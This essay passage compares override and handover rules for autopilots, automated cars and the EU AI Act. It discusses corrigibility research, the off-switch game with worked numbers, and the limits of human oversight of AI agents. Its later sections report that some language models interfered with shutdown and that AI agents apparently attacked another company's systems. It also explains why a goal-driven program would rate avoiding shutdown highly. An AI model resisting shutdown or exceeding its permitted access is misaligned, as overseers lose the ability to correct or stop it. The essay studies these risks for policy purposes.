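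The 2025 proposal stops at Level 2, so it does not address the hardest question, which is when an aircraft may reject its pilot's commands. It also covers only systems that learn from data, which excludes conventional autopilots, whose control laws are written by engineers. An autopilot based on machine learning would presumably have to meet both the AI specifications and CS 25.1329. Machine learning does not remove the out-of-trim problem, because a learned controller that treated a pilot's push as a gust would trim against it, as the A300-600's autopilot did.

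### Five points of comparison

| | Autopilot rule and FAA guidance | UN Regulation 157 | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the human acts | Control column or wheel, thrust levers, disconnect button | Steering wheel, pedals, off switch | On the output, or through a "stop" button or procedure |
| What counts as an override | Force against an engaged autopilot, even if accidental | A push above a threshold of force and duration, or harder braking | A decision to set aside or reverse an output |
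| Handover | At once, with no more than a minor transient in normal conditions | At least ten seconds' notice, then the car stops itself | A halt in a safe state |
| Working against the human | Allowed if it creates no potential hazard | Allowed if the driver's input risks an imminent collision | Not addressed |
| Warning | Before some disconnections, and after every one | Before handover, growing more insistent | No particular alert |

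EASA's proposal would not add a column of its own, because the controls and alerts would depend on the aircraft system involved.

The largest difference is in the fourth row. The regulators of autopilots and cars assumed that a person and a machine might push in opposite directions at the same moment, and specified what should happen. Article 14 describes a person who reviews an output and then accepts or rejects it. That works for a program that recommends whom to interview, but not for software that keeps acting while a person tries to correct it, because overriding one output doesn't stop the next. On the 737 MAX, the pilots' corrections to MCAS took effect each time, but the software issued another command five seconds later.

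Regulation 157 also covers a push below the override threshold less fully than the FAA's rules do. A car has no stabilizer to run out of position, but its steering software often adds up past errors and corrects for the total, so that it can hold the lane in a steady crosswind. If a driver keeps pushing lightly on the wheel, that total may keep growing, and the car may lurch when the driver lets go. The override paragraphs do not mention this, although the regulation's general ban on unreasonable risk would cover it.

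The rows on handover and warning depend on each other. A system that can keep itself safe for ten seconds can give ten seconds' warning, but one that hands over immediately has to warn earlier, while it still has some capacity in reserve. The FAA's "bark before bite" alerts follow this reasoning. Article 14 requires neither a safe handover period nor an early warning, so a supplier could meet its wording with a stop button and good instructions, leaving the overseer to work out when the system needs to be stopped.

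### Corrigibility

All these rules assume that the system will let people correct it, a property AI safety researchers call corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it or shut it down, even though its goals give it reasons to resist.

A program can resist being shut down without having a survival instinct. Suppose it chooses whatever action best achieves some goal. If it can foresee that being switched off would stop it from achieving that goal, it will rate actions that prevent its shutdown above actions that permit it, unless its designers have addressed this.

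Soares and colleagues say a corrigible system should tolerate or help with correction and should not deceive or manipulate the people responsible for it. They also say it should keep its shutdown mechanism working, or at least report that it is broken, and pass these properties on to any new systems it builds.

The paper then examined adjusting the program's goals so that it scores equally well whether or not someone presses the button. Such a program gains nothing by stopping people from pressing the button, but it also gains nothing by keeping the button working, and it might let the button fail if maintaining it would lower its score. The paper found no design that met all the requirements, even in a small mathematical model.

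In aviation, people maintain the override. Under the FAA's 1997 proposal, airlines would regularly test the function that disconnects the A300-600's autopilot when a pilot applies enough force to the controls, and the autopilot would not affect whether they did.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) finds that a machine can have a reason of its own to leave its off switch alone if it is uncertain about what people want.

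In the game, a robot considering an action can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a human either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off. The robot is trying to do what the human values but does not know exactly what that is, while the human does.

Suppose the robot estimates that the action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human never makes a mistake, the human allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 on average. The robot does best to wait and has no reason to disable the switch, because the human's ability to use it raises the average value from −0.2 to 0.6.

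If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, the good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and the bad one with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth 0.6(1 − *e*) − 0.8*e*, or 0.6 − 1.4*e*. This falls to zero when the human is wrong three times in seven, about 43 percent. Above that rate, the robot does better to switch itself off.

A more confident robot has less reason to wait. If it assigns probability 0.9 to the action being good, acting at once is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and waiting is worth 0.9 − 1.1*e*, so waiting is better only if the human's error rate *e* is below about 18 percent.

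| Human's error rate | Waiting, if the robot gives 0.6 to the good outcome | Waiting, if it gives 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 50% | −0.10 | 0.35 |
| Best alternative to waiting | 0 (switch off) | 0.70 (act) |

With a human who errs a quarter of the time, the doubtful robot waits and the confident one goes ahead, which is the right decision if its confidence is justified. If the true probability that the action is good is only 0.6, the confident robot gets −0.2 on average where waiting would have earned 0.25, and it won't learn this from the human because it never asks. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) argues more generally that the robot's deference depends on its beliefs about human values being roughly right. A mistake in programming those beliefs can also stop it from deferring, and that is when an off switch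 is most useful.

This suggests that people should be able to stop a machine whether or not it calculates that stopping is a good idea. The autopilot's disconnect button works that way, since the autopilot disconnects without checking whether the pilot's decision is right.

### An AI agent has no control column

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser or a company's software. Its user is in some ways like an airline pilot. The agent can change things the user is not watching, and a series of small corrections may hide how far it has strayed from what the user wanted. Stopping the agent does not undo its work. If it has moved half of a company's records to a new database, a user who presses stop may not know that the records are split between two databases, much as a pilot who takes over from an autopilot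 may not know that the aircraft is out of trim.

An autopilot has no model of its pilot. At Nagoya it opposed the crew because its software treated their push on the control column like any other disturbance. It could not have predicted that they would reach for the disconnect button, let alone prevented them. An AI agent is trained on a great deal of text about how people behave and can infer that someone may stop it. Whether it would act on that inference depends on its training, an issue that does not arise in certifying autopilots.

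AI agents also lack a physical override. An A300-600 pilot who pushed the control column hard enough moved the elevator, whatever the autopilot commanded. A user usually corrects an agent by typing an instruction, which works only if the agent interprets it and complies. A control outside the agent, such as one that ends its process or revokes its passwords, would be closer to the autopilot's disconnect button. Even that may not be enough if the agent has started other programs that keep running without it.

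AI systems cannot be relied on to comply. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, reported that some models interfered with a shutdown they had been told to allow. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) found that the company's agents had likely attacked another company's systems in July 2026.

An agent may also act too fast for a person to intervene. In the off-switch game, the human decides before anything happens. If the robot with the 0.6 estimate acts first, the human can only repair the damage afterward. When he can undo half the harm of a bad action, the expected value is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2. When he can undo none of it, the value is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, the same as having no human at all. A payment can sometimes be recalled, but publishing a password is irreversible. The power to reverse an output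 under Article 14 is useless for irreversible actions, and a person can control them only by approving them beforehand.

An agent that asks for approval before every action saves little work, and people who receive a hundred requests a day will start to accept them without reading. Designers of out-of-trim alerts face the same problem. It seems sensible to require approval more often the harder an action is to undo, and to rely on an override for the rest.

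### When the override is the mistake

Human control can also cause an accident. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had collision avoidance systems, which work out which airplane should climb and which should descend. The Tupolev's system signaled its crew to climb, but an air traffic controller had just told them to descend, and they followed the controller. The DHL crew descended, as their system directed. The airplanes collided, killing all 71 people on board. The German BFU's investigation found that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew had continued to descend against their system's instruction.

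In Article 14's terms, the crew disregarded an output. One of them pointed out the contradiction, and their rules did not make clear enough which instruction took priority, so they were not careless. But the automatic system had better information than the controller, because it had data on what both airplanes had been told to do.

The Nagoya crash alone cannot show how often people are wrong to overrule a machine, but researchers have measured this in other fields. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied American judges who could override a program's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. When they overrode it, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the program would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10 percent did better than the program.

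*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. This fits the off-switch game, in which the human's value depends on how often they are right when the machine is wrong.

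These results don't transfer directly to a cockpit. Judges decide case by case and have time to think, and the experiments mostly measured accuracy under ordinary conditions. An override in an airplane or an automated car matters most when something has failed. A person who usually does worse than the machine may still be the only one who can tell that a sensor is frozen, so the average performance of the two together is weak evidence of how they would perform in a failure.

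Article 14 warns against relying too much on a system but does not mention the opposite error, in which a person overrules a system that was right. Regulation 157 addresses that error by letting the car suppress a dangerous input. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He argued that requiring oversight can make matters worse, because it gives agencies a reason to use a flawed program and somebody to blame when it fails. He proposed that an agency should have to produce evidence that people can oversee a program effectively before relying on them to do so. The autopilot rule comes closer to this than Article 14 does, because a manufacturer has to show what happens when a pilot pushes on the column and then lets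 go.
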